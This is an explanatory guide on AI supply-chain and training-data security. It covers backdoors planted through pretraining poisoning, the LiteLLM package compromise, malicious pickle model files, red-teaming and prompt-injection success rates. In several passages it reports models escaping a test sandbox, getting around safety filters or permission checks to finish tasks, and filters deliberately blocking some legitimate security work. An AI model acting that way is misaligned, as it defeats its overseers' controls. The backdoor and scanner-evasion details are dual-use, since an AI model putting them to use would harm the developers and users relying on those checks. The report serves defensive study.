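Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes an agent download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then used only clean data to train the models as agents. In one version, the trigger was a folder name that the target company might already use, so the attacker would not have to put it there. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts.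 The figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters instead, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%.

A dangerous backdoor can survive clean post-training, and the larger models were more vulnerable. But 0.1% of this training set was about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 and used the rare string, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. They didn't test the folder name with so few documents. Nobody has yet shown that a few hundred web pages are enough to make a finished agent run an attacker's program.

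Graf and colleagues found the opposite effect of model size. They poisoned training data to make models prefer one company over its rival. At the highest dose, the poison shifted a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preferences by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning, and larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones. The difference may come from the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning data often includes opinions and recommendations, but a trigger may never appear in it, so the model may not learn to ignore the trigger.

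### What an analyst would see

A developer's crawler, the program that collects web pages, downloads the attacker's page along with billions of others. The company's own software opens the connection to a public website and brings back plain text. The attack involves no stolen password and no malware for the EDR to recognise, so the SOC receives no alert. The harm appears months later, as a strange answer from a released model, and by then the page may no longer exist.

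An attacker who breaks into the developer's storage and edits the data there does leave traces for the analyst, in logins and changed files.

An analyst might also detect the attack on a customer's laptop. If an agent like those of Hu and colleagues ran the attacker's program, the laptop's EDR would record a new process and a connection to an unfamiliar address. The customer's analyst could isolate the laptop, but would have little reason to suspect that the cause was a web page published the year before.

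### The engineer's work before training

The AI security engineer starts by recording each document's provenance: where it came from, when, and who collected it. If a source later turns out to be bad, these records help the engineer find which models trained on it. They don't detect poison, since an accurate record of a poisoned blog looks like any other record. In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) found that the usual templates for describing datasets and models leave out security, and that developers often don't fill them in. Appel proposes adding a security section.

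The engineer also limits who can change the stored data, and logs every change. That helps against intruders and dishonest staff, but not against text that was already poisoned when it arrived. Post-training data needs the same care, particularly when it comes from outside. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

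To record a fixed version of the data, the engineer computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. Hashes matter most for datasets published as lists of web addresses, because each user downloads the contents separately. An attacker can buy an expired address on the list and put something else there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that this could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images in a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, for roughly $60. A hash taken when the list was made would expose the swap, though it would also reject pages whose owners had made harmless edits. If the page was already poisoned when the hash was taken, the hash will still match.

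Filtering removes spam, text in the wrong language and poor writing, and it would probably catch much random gibberish. But Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary technical prose that stated the attacker's rule as a fact. It worked better than imitation conversations that would be easier to spot. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 good ones. Most filter settings caught none of the poison, and the best caught less than half.

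False alarms matter less here than in a SOC, because nobody has to investigate a rejected web page and a developer can do without some good text. Missed poison matters more. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work and 100 were not, so a filter would have had to remove at least 60% of the poison to get down to 100. If the attacker had published 2,500 documents, the filter would have had to remove at least 96%.

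Removing duplicates stops an attacker from getting thousands of copies of one text into the training data, at least when the copies are whole pages. It made no difference in Graf and colleagues' test, probably because each comment was on a different page. They suggest treating comments separately from the main text, and comparing snapshots of a page taken at different times to see what strangers have added.

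*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes another defence, which is to have a language model rewrite the training text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed cruder poison, such as gibberish, but kept about two thirds of the false claims. This makes sense, since a good rewrite should preserve what a text claims.

### Testing a finished model for triggers

Ordinary tests rarely find a backdoor because they don't contain its trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. An engineer can test suspicious phrases, but there are far too many possible triggers to try them all.

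Microsoft (2026) has built a scanner that helps find backdoored models. These models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then checks which fragments change its behaviour in suspicious ways. It found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Those figures are for backdoors with a fixed output, and Microsoft says that more variable behaviour, such as writing insecure code, is harder to find. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so a bank that rents a model over the internet can't use the scanner and has to ask the supplier what checks it made.

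Newer methods have a similar weakness against an attacker who prepares for them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to read part of a backdoor's trigger from the weights without running the model. The method worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, but on none of the 16 that the attacker had trained to defeat it. A clean scan is therefore decent evidence that a model has no ordinary backdoor, but weak evidence that it has no backdoor designed to evade the scan.

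### Deciding whether to retrain

If a scan finds a trigger, the most reliable repair is to remove the poisoned documents and restart training from a point before they were used. This can mean repeating most of an expensive training run, and it only works if someone can find the documents, which is easier with good provenance records.

Further training on clean data is cheaper and sometimes enough. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. Training on examples that taught the opposite behaviour worked much faster and, in one model, cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero. But the researchers knew what the backdoor did, which an engineer may not. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, disabled a backdoor planted in fine-tuning. Hu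 and colleagues' backdoor survived the same kind of training almost unchanged. *Be Kind, Rewrite* says it is still unknown how to remove learned backdoors effectively from deployed models.

While they decide, the engineer can block the trigger in users' input. Microsoft found that partial or misspelled triggers often work too, so the block has to cover variations. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which can help even when nobody knows the trigger. Neither measure removes the backdoor, so a copy of the model running elsewhere would still have it.

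### Has it happened?

There is no well-established case of an attacker planting a backdoor in a widely used language model through its training data. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) makes the best-known claim of one, but also says that well-documented cases have been rare. According to the security company Lakera, hidden prompts in code comments on the code-sharing site GitHub ended up in the training data of a DeepSeek model, and months later a certain phrase made the model follow the planted instructions, even without internet access. This suggests poisoning, but outsiders can't inspect DeepSeek's training data to confirm where the model learned the response.

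Other stories that people call poisoning probably involve no training. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published a page naming himself the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours, which is too fast for a training run, so they had almost certainly found the page through a web search. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses ways to poison models. The article's example of a success is an AI search summary that said Donald Trump had died of rabies. The search company can fix that by dropping the page from its results, without retraining a model.

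## A compromised component inside an AI company's software

AI products depend on a lot of software that their makers didn't write, much of it from public collections such as the Python Package Index (PyPI), which distributes free packages for Python, the main programming language of machine learning. A supply-chain attacker can tamper with one of these packages and wait for people to install it. Unlike poisoned web text, which does its harm inside a model, a malicious package has to run on a computer, so it leaves records that an analyst can search.

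The best-documented recent case is the compromise of LiteLLM, a package that lets a program use language models from many suppliers through a single gateway. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. The gateway holds an API key (a password one program uses to access another) for each supplier, and often keys to the company's cloud servers. Trend Micro, a security company, argues that these keys make gateways especially valuable to attackers, although it doesn't think these attackers were targeting AI companies specifically.

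### How the attackers got in

The attackers, a group called TeamPCP, reached LiteLLM through a security tool. *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) traces the campaign back to 19 March, when the group used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, a free program that checks software for known vulnerabilities. The group also tampered with an add-on that runs Trivy automatically whenever a project builds a new release. Developers often specify such an add-on by a version label, which anyone who controls the add-on can move to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 labels, so a project using the same label as the week before could get malware.

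LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their automated builds, and in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) they say they believe the compromise began there. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the official advisory, is more definite and attributes the compromise to a publishing token exposed through Trivy. The attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's public source code, so anyone who reviewed that code would have found nothing wrong.

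### What the malware took

Version 1.82.7 started the malware when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. Version 1.82.8 included a file that Python runs every time it starts, so any Python program in the same installation would set off the malware, even one that never used LiteLLM.

The malware collected database passwords, keys to cloud accounts and servers, settings files, the history of typed commands and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted all this and sent it to a web address chosen to look like LiteLLM's. It also tried to install a small program that would keep checking the attackers' server for more software to run. If it found the right credentials for a cluster (a group of servers managed together), it tried to spread to every server in it.

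Intruders used LiteLLM to get into Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor. Information from the breach also helped outsiders guess the online location of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. They could then use the model, which is different from having a copy of its weights.

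### How a crashed laptop gave it away

Callum McMahon, a software engineer at the AI company FutureSearch, was the first person to report the malware to PyPI, after his laptop froze. His code editor had downloaded version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM because one of the company's plug-ins depended on it. FutureSearch explains in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware had a bug. It started a new copy of Python, which set off the malware again, and this repeated until the machine crashed.

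Most of the times below come from FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), which includes McMahon's record of the day.

| Time (UTC), 24 March | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | The first malicious version appears on PyPI. |
| 10:52 | The attackers upload version 1.82.8. |
| 10:58 | McMahon's editor downloads it. |
| 11:09 | With about 11,000 processes running, McMahon forces the laptop to restart. |
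| 11:40 | He and an AI coding assistant trace the crash to LiteLLM. |
| 11:58 | He confirms that PyPI is still distributing the malware, and emails PyPI. |
| 12:04 | FutureSearch's public warning reaches Reddit. |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM, so nobody can install it. |
| 16:15 | The official advisory appears. |

The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), which is the source of the quarantine time in the table. LiteLLM's developers say about 40 minutes, but that can't be right, since McMahon downloaded a fresh copy 66 minutes after the attackers uploaded it.

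PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) had earlier reported over 40,000. Neither number is a count of victims, because automated builds may download the same package many times a day. If the downloads came at a steady rate, about 60,000 of the 119,000 happened before anyone reported a problem.

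The AI assistant, Anthropic's Claude Code, at first told McMahon that the strange commands were not malware. It took them for its own, since it also passes encoded snippets to Python. It kept offering harmless explanations for nearly half an hour, until a search of installed packages found the malicious file. FutureSearch concludes that developers without security training can now warn others much faster. McMahon's case partly supports this, since he went from a frozen laptop to a public warning in about an hour. But he was lucky that the malware had a bug, and he had to keep pressing the assistant to investigate.

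The assistant's mistake also suggests why a SOC might have missed the malware. An EDR rule that flags encoded Python commands would fire constantly at a company where developers use AI coding tools. A rule that flags a single process reading many stored keys and then contacting an unfamiliar address would probably have worked better.

### Dividing up the response

Suppose a bank's customer assistant uses LiteLLM, and someone at the bank reads FutureSearch's warning just after noon. The schedule below is an illustration, but many of its steps come from advice from Datadog Security Labs and LiteLLM.

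| Time after the warning | Security analyst | AI security engineer | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Blocks the attackers' addresses, searches network logs for earlier connections to them and isolates affected machines | Lists the products, agents and test systems that use LiteLLM, directly or through another package | Searches build logs for the two version numbers and stops new installations |
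| Hours 2 to 4 | Revokes stolen keys, starting with those that can publish code or create servers | Works out which models, datasets and customer records each key could open, and which could change them | Moves products to a clean version of LiteLLM |
| Hours 5 to 8 | Looks for the program the malware leaves behind, and for logins with stolen keys | Compares weights, datasets and agents' instructions with earlier copies | Reviews software the bank has published since the infection |
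| Second day | Keeps watching for stolen keys and writes up the incident | Decides whether to restore or retrain any model, and tests the assistant before it goes back online | Rebuilds affected machines from clean copies |

Responders may find nothing left to isolate in the first hour, because automated builds often run on temporary machines that disappear within minutes. The only trace may be a line in a build log, and LiteLLM published scripts that search for such lines. Finding the package on a machine doesn't prove that the malware ran, especially with version 1.82.7, but Datadog Security Labs advises against assuming a machine is safe unless someone can show that the malware never ran there.

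The analyst also needs to contain a machine before putting new keys on it, or the malware may steal those too. McMahon had deleted the malicious files, but reopening his editor set off the malware again, and he had to ask the assistant to check that the files were gone.

Revoking keys requires both the analyst and the engineer. The analyst can revoke a key in seconds but may not know that the fraud team's model depends on it. The engineer would know this, and could say which products will stop working and whether the bank can do without them until evening.

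The engineer then has to decide whether any model needs rebuilding. This malware copied secrets, and nobody has reported that it altered models. If a stolen key could only read the training data, the problem would be confidentiality, and retraining wouldn't help. If the key could also change the data, the engineer would compare each file's hash with one recorded before 24 March and kept somewhere the key couldn't reach. If any hashes didn't match, restoring an old copy would probably be enough, unless the bank had trained a model on the altered data. That model would need the same treatment as one trained on poisoned web pages.

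### Repairs that last

Removing the malicious version of LiteLLM ends this attack but does not prevent later ones. Three days later, malicious versions of telnyx, a package for telephone services, were on PyPI for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

The most effective repair is to pin package versions instead of installing the newest ones. A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package a product uses, and the installer rejects anything else. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations had no pinned version and took the latest. LiteLLM's own ready-made server package pinned its versions, so its users were not affected.

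PyPI also recommends a "dependency cooldown", which makes the installer ignore any version less than, say, three days old. That would have blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM and telnyx. But it would also delay urgent security patches, which can be dangerous when attackers move as quickly as they did at the federal agency, so an organisation needs a way to exempt those patches. Cooldowns also rely on somebody else finding the malware before the cooldown ends. If every developer had waited three days, no laptop would have crashed on 24 March, and discovery would have depended on the researchers who scan new packages.

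Package makers can help by replacing long-lived publishing tokens, which a thief can use months later, with ones that expire quickly. LiteLLM and telnyx have both done this. An analyst or an engineer could set up any of these protections, but in many companies the developers who run the build system are responsible for them instead.

### Model files that run code

Some model files can run code, just as a package like LiteLLM can. People may be less careful with a model file than with a package because they think of it as a large table of numbers.

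Pickle is Python's built-in method of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and the program that opens the file carries them out in order. One kind of instruction calls a Python function by name, with whatever values the file supplies. This is useful for rebuilding complicated objects, but the function can also be one that runs commands on the computer. An attacker can take a working model saved as a pickle file and put an instruction to download malware in front of it. The model then loads and answers questions as usual.

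PyTorch, the most popular software for building models, has long used pickle to save weights. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has by default accepted only a short list of approved instructions when loading a file. Earlier versions had the same restriction as an option, but a flaw let malicious files bypass it.

Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, avoids the problem by leaving out instructions. The file lists the name, size and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, so a loader only has to copy them into memory. The engineer can convert an old pickle file to safetensors on an isolated machine and allow only the converted file into the bank's systems. The model can still be unsafe, because a backdoor in the numbers survives the conversion. Some models also come with separate Python files that users must run, and those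 need the same review as any other program.

Scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them and flag dangerous ones, but they miss some. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that got past the site's scanner. The attackers had used an unusual compression format and damaged the files just after the malicious instruction. The scanner couldn't process the damaged files properly, but Python would have run the malicious instruction before reaching the damage.

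### Signatures and inventories

A digital signature lets a user check that a file came from the holder of a particular secret key and hasn't changed since. Signatures work for both packages and model weights. LiteLLM has signed its ready-made server packages since the attack. A hash inside the package offers much less protection. The malicious LiteLLM package listed the correct hash for its malicious file, because the attackers had made both the file and the hash.

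PyPI supports a related record, called an attestation, that shows whether a release came from a project's usual build process. An attestation would have helped with LiteLLM, since the attackers bypassed that process. It might not have helped with Trivy, because the attackers got Trivy's normal release system to build and distribute their malicious version, so an attestation from that system could have been genuine.

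An inventory, often called a bill of materials, lists the components of a product. For an AI product, it should include models and datasets as well as packages, with the source, version and hash of each. A company with an inventory can find out in minutes whether it uses LiteLLM, though the inventory doesn't stop an attack. The inventory also has to cover more than the finished product. McMahon's project was locked to an old, safe version of LiteLLM, but the malware came in through a plug-in for his editor.

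### The intrusion at Anthropic

Attackers can enter a company's systems through an outside supplier's software even if nobody has tampered with it. On 26 October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026) that the agents exploited third-party software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. Neither company has named the suppliers or the vulnerabilities.

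Cathedral says its agents accessed salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirms that they accessed a "limited set" of sales, HR and IT systems, but says they did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

The companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. That statement doesn't specify how much activity the monitoring missed, and Anthropic hasn't said how long the agents had been inside by then. Anthropic also says that Cathedral overstated the national security implications and did not disclose all of its testing. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's further claim that Cathedral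 first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. This is compatible with the 12 hours if Cathedral counted from when it turned to the suppliers' software. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice.

This was mostly analysts' work for Anthropic's defenders, even though the attackers were AI agents and the victim makes AI models. The useful records were logins and requests to business software. An AI security engineer might have helped by explaining what an outsider could learn from the messages about unreleased models.

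### Stealing the weights

An intruder who wanted Anthropic's weights would have needed the same kinds of skill, plus a route from the business systems to the servers that store the weights. Stealing the file is a conventional intrusion, while copying a model through its answers is a separate problem. The theft is unusual because a company can't cancel a stolen copy of a model the way it can cancel a stolen password, and patching the server afterwards doesn't get the copy back.

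The size of a model helps defenders because more data takes longer to steal. A model with 500 billion weights stored at two bytes each takes up a terabyte. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in a little over two hours, perhaps before an analyst next checks the alerts. If the storage servers could send out only ten megabits per second, the same theft would take more than nine days. An analyst can watch for the transfer, and the engineer can say how much data those servers need to send in normal use, which determines how low the limit can be.

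Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) set out the best-known scheme for protecting weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the US research institute RAND. They define five security levels by the attackers a company could probably stop at each. Level 1 is enough against amateurs and level 2 against professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 covers criminal groups and dishonest insiders, level 4 covers routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 covers those states' top-priority operations. The report sorts 38 ways to get at weights into nine groups, only one of which is specific to AI. The others include stolen credentials, compromised suppliers, bribed staff and physical break-ins. So the report's advice is also conventional, and includes keeping few copies of the weights, limiting who can access them, and monitoring every system that holds a copy.

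The levels are based on the assumption that attackers with more resources are generally more skilled. That was more reasonable in 2024 than it is now, when a startup a few months old can send AI agents into a leading lab's business systems. A company that has planned only for amateurs may now face much more capable ones than it expected.

The two jobs overlap most in these cases, because intruders usually exploit passwords, packages and servers, while the damage depends on what a model can do and who relies on it. Analysts often lack that knowledge of models and their users. They may see a large file leave a server without realising that it was a model, or restore an assistant from backup without checking its instructions. Engineers may know every model and agent in the company but little about investigating a break-in. McMahon's assistant deleted both copies of the malicious file before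 he had asked to see its full contents. The text survived in the assistant's records, but an experienced analyst would have saved a copy first.

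## Preparing an AI product for release: design review, attack testing and fixes

The federal agency and LiteLLM's users were responding to attacks that had already happened. An AI security engineer does much of the job before a product has any customers. The engineer looks for weaknesses in the design, attacks the product to see which can be exploited, and works with its developers to fix them.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team at Microsoft tests AI products by attacking them. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products.

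### What Microsoft's red team tested and found

Apps and features made up 45% of the generative AI products Microsoft red-teamed, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (assistants built into other software) 15%, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. So about three quarters were software built around a model rather than models on their own.

The team plans an operation by identifying the harm a product could do, then working backwards to how an attacker could cause it. The same model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patients' records, where a made-up detail is much more serious. For each finding, the team records the system, the person involved (who may be an ordinary user who meant no harm), the method, the weakness and the resulting harm.

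In one case study, the team tested a model that accepts pictures as well as text. The model refused harmful requests in typed text but often complied when the testers put the instructions inside an image. This attack required no advanced mathematics, whereas academic researchers often design attacks by computing gradients, which show how each small change to an input would affect the model's output. Computing gradients usually requires the model's weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to try simple methods first, as real attackers do, because rewording a prompt by hand often works just as well. Simple attacks take little effort to try, though the five case studies don't establish how often they worked across all 100 products.

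Another case had little to do with AI. An app that used a model to process videos relied on an old version of FFmpeg, a free video program, that had a known flaw called server-side request forgery. This flaw lets an outsider make a server send requests to internal systems they can't reach directly. A tester who only typed prompts into the app would have missed it. The fix was a software update, as it was for GeoServer at the federal agency.

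Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn against treating red teaming as a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a score. A benchmark makes models easy to compare, but it can't reveal a kind of harm that its designers never thought of. The researchers recommend using automation to cover many possible attacks and people to judge the results.

That account describes products from 2024 and earlier, when fewer of them could take actions. Anthropic's newer *System Card* (2026) covers the testing of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic tested the model in seven areas before releasing it in September 2026. Its staff ran most of the tests, and outside testers' findings contributed to the decision to launch. Testing the areas separately showed that the model resisted indirect prompt injection better than any earlier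 Claude model on an outside benchmark, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

### Mapping the product

Before testing any attacks, the engineer writes a threat model, which describes what attackers could want from a system, how they might get it and what would stop them. Suppose a bank wants its assistant to explain loan rules, look up a customer's transactions and freeze a lost card. The engineer lists the assets and diagrams how data moves through the system. The model receives the customer's question along with the bank's instructions, requests documents or records, and receives the results before it answers. The engineer then writes down what each component is allowed to do.

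| Component | What it may do | What it must not do | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | Read approved loan rules | Change or add documents | Its account can only read |
| Record lookup | Fetch the logged-in customer's transactions | Fetch anyone else's | The database checks the login, whatever the model requests |
| Card service | Freeze the customer's own card | Unfreeze cards or move money | The service offers the model no such command |
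| Chat window | Display the answer | Run code in the customer's browser | The website treats answers as plain text |

All four limits hold even if an attacker fully controls what the model writes. Telling the model never to reveal other people's transactions would be much weaker protection.

This review is most useful before anyone writes the software. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) attributes the most expensive safety failures to early design mistakes, such as giving an agent a tool without thinking through what could go wrong. By the time a red team finds such a mistake, the product is mostly built. Clarity is a free program that asks developers about their plans and stores the answers alongside the code. Microsoft gives no figures for how many failures Clarity prevents. Without Clarity, someone at the bank could still ask whether the assistant needs to freeze cards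 or could just give the customer a phone number.

### Threat modelling that starts from AI assets

A conventional threat model covers things like servers, accounts and stored files. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues extend it to eight types of AI asset: inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model weights, training and design settings, the criteria for testing or monitoring a model, and the results. Their method has five steps:

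1. Note what each vulnerability in the product would let an attacker do to each asset.
2. For every model or dataset from outside, note how much control an attacker might already have had over it, and why. A supplier's reputation or good provenance records can justify more trust.
3. Break each known attack down into the least control it requires over each asset.
4. Check whether the vulnerabilities and assumptions together give an attacker everything the attack requires.
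5. Choose where to stop the attacks that are possible.

An attacker who plants a backdoor in an image filter that blocks offensive adverts must also be able to submit an advert containing the trigger. The engineer can therefore stop the attack without cleaning the training data. Having a second, independent model check each advert might be cheaper than retraining the filter.

The method's most useful addition is the ability to add to something without being able to read it, which Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call "contribute". In conventional security, someone who can change a file can usually read it too. But a stranger who posts a web page can add to a model's training data without seeing the rest, and a conventional review might list that person as having no access.

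The method also helps specialists work together. A hardware expert may know that a chip fault would let an attacker briefly alter a model's weights, but not know what attacks that makes possible. The expert can record the fault in the shared terms, and an AI specialist can work out the consequences.

The evidence for the method consists of worked examples and includes no trial comparing teams that used it with teams that didn't. In an example about a company's document-search assistant, the main weak point was the filter that checks prompts, which many engineers would have guessed. An example about a coding agent is more persuasive. The agent adds one of the company's private packages to a project but doesn't specify where to get it. The build software then downloads an attacker's package of the same name from a public site. The danger comes from letting the agent both edit the list of packages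 and run the build, two permissions that look reasonable separately.

### Choosing and running the attacks

The testers and the product's owner first agree on rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may attack, which methods are off limits and how they will report what they find. For the bank, the rules might allow attacks on a copy of the assistant with invented customers but forbid freezing real cards.

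AI red teams seem to neglect this step. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional red teaming. None of the AI papers reported this kind of preparation or a scan for ordinary vulnerabilities, and none of the conventional papers reported an attack on an AI component. Published papers may not reflect what companies do, though. Microsoft's team found the FFmpeg flaw, so at least one AI red team looks for ordinary vulnerabilities as well as AI-specific ones.

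The engineer chooses attacks by matching attackers to the harms they could cause. At the bank, a customer might try to see someone else's transactions, and a stranger who can get text into the loan documents might try to make the assistant quote a false interest rate. Lists of known attacks help the engineer find others. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories after a year of attacks on working agents. One is material planted early in a long session to distort the agent's later decisions. Another is an agent revealing which tools it has and when it asks for approval. Many of the most damaging attacks by Microsoft's testers depended on such details, which the testers often got just by asking.

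*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends having a language model generate many attack prompts, then having people try attacks that need several steps or knowledge of the setting. Testers should read the full record of each attempt as well as the final answer, because an assistant might refuse to show another customer's transactions after it has already fetched them.

The test environment needs protection too. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in the sandbox (the closed environment where testers ran it) and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but a bank would not want this to happen on a machine with access to real accounts.

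Testers should also design attacks for the product they are testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tried this in January 2025 on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack got the agent to follow planted instructions 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the best new attack worked 81% of the time on tasks not used during development. The model is now two years old, so the percentages are out of date, but a low success rate for old attacks is still weak evidence that a product is safe.

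A score for the same model in another product is also weak evidence. VentureBeat reports that one prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed 200 times out of 200 in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack worked 17.8% of the time on the first attempt without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the figure was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

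### Why one test proves little

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. Testers therefore repeat attacks and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. If an attack on the bank's assistant works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent of the others, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

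- Chance that one attempt fails: 99%.
- Chance that 100 attempts all fail: 0.99^100, or about 37%.
- Chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds: 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

A tester who tried the attack once would probably call the assistant safe, even though an attacker could quickly try it 100 times with a simple script and would probably succeed.

Suppose the engineer makes 300 independent attempts and they all fail. If the true success rate were 1%, this would happen about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%, but not that it is zero. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is three divided by the number of failed attempts, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row.

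Real attack attempts are often not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks worked 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. A likely explanation is that 4.7% is an average over attacks that work fairly often and attacks that almost never work, and repeating the second kind doesn't help much.

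The engineer should report the attack success rate for each task as well as the average. CAISI tried to make an agent carry out five harmful tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The theft seldom worked, but it would do far more damage than the email.

The 1% limit also applies only to the attacks the engineer tried. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, discusses a system that had withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts. By the rule of thumb, the success rate for attempts like those was below 0.05%. Willison still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated method might get through.

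### Fixing, retesting and logging

When an attack works, the engineer first looks for a design change that would make it harmless. If the assistant reveals another customer's transactions, the lasting fix is a check in the database on which records each customer may see. Rewording the assistant's instructions might block the tester's exact prompt but not a slightly different one. Some weaknesses are in the model itself and have no complete fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack, measurement and repair, with the aim of making an attack take more money and effort than it is worth.

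Each successful attack then becomes a regression test, which developers rerun whenever they change the product. RAMPART, the other tool in Microsoft's May 2026 release, runs such tests automatically. If the bank's developers give the assistant a new tool, they can add a test for it in the same change. Developers write and run the tests themselves, so they don't have to wait for a red team. They can also recreate a real incident as a test and check that their fix works against variations of the attack.

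RAMPART can repeat a test and apply a rule such as "this action must be safe in at least 80 percent of runs". That threshold may be fine for minor mistakes, but it is far too lenient for the bank's transactions. An attacker with a 20% chance of success per attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Small samples can also let an agent pass when it falls below the threshold. An agent that is safe only 70% of the time would pass a ten-run test about 38% of the time.

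The engineer also needs to retest harmless requests, because a fix can make the assistant refuse them. Anthropic knowingly let Fable 5.1's filters block some legitimate cybersecurity work to leave a wider safety margin.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends running an agent in "shadow mode" before release, so that it receives real requests but can't change anything. This shows how people use the product and can expose problems too rare for ordinary tests to catch. When Anthropic's own staff used Mythos 5.1 before its release, monitoring found that it sometimes got around safety filters or faulty permission checks to finish a task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. Even at 0.01%, a test of 300 responses would have had only about a 3% chance of including one such case.

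Finally, the engineer sets up logs for daily use. The bank's assistant should log the customer's messages, the documents and records it fetches, every request it makes to the card service, and the versions of the model and its instructions. Without the versions, the bank may be unable to reproduce an incident after the next update. The logs will contain private financial details, so the engineer also has to limit who can read them and how long the bank keeps them.

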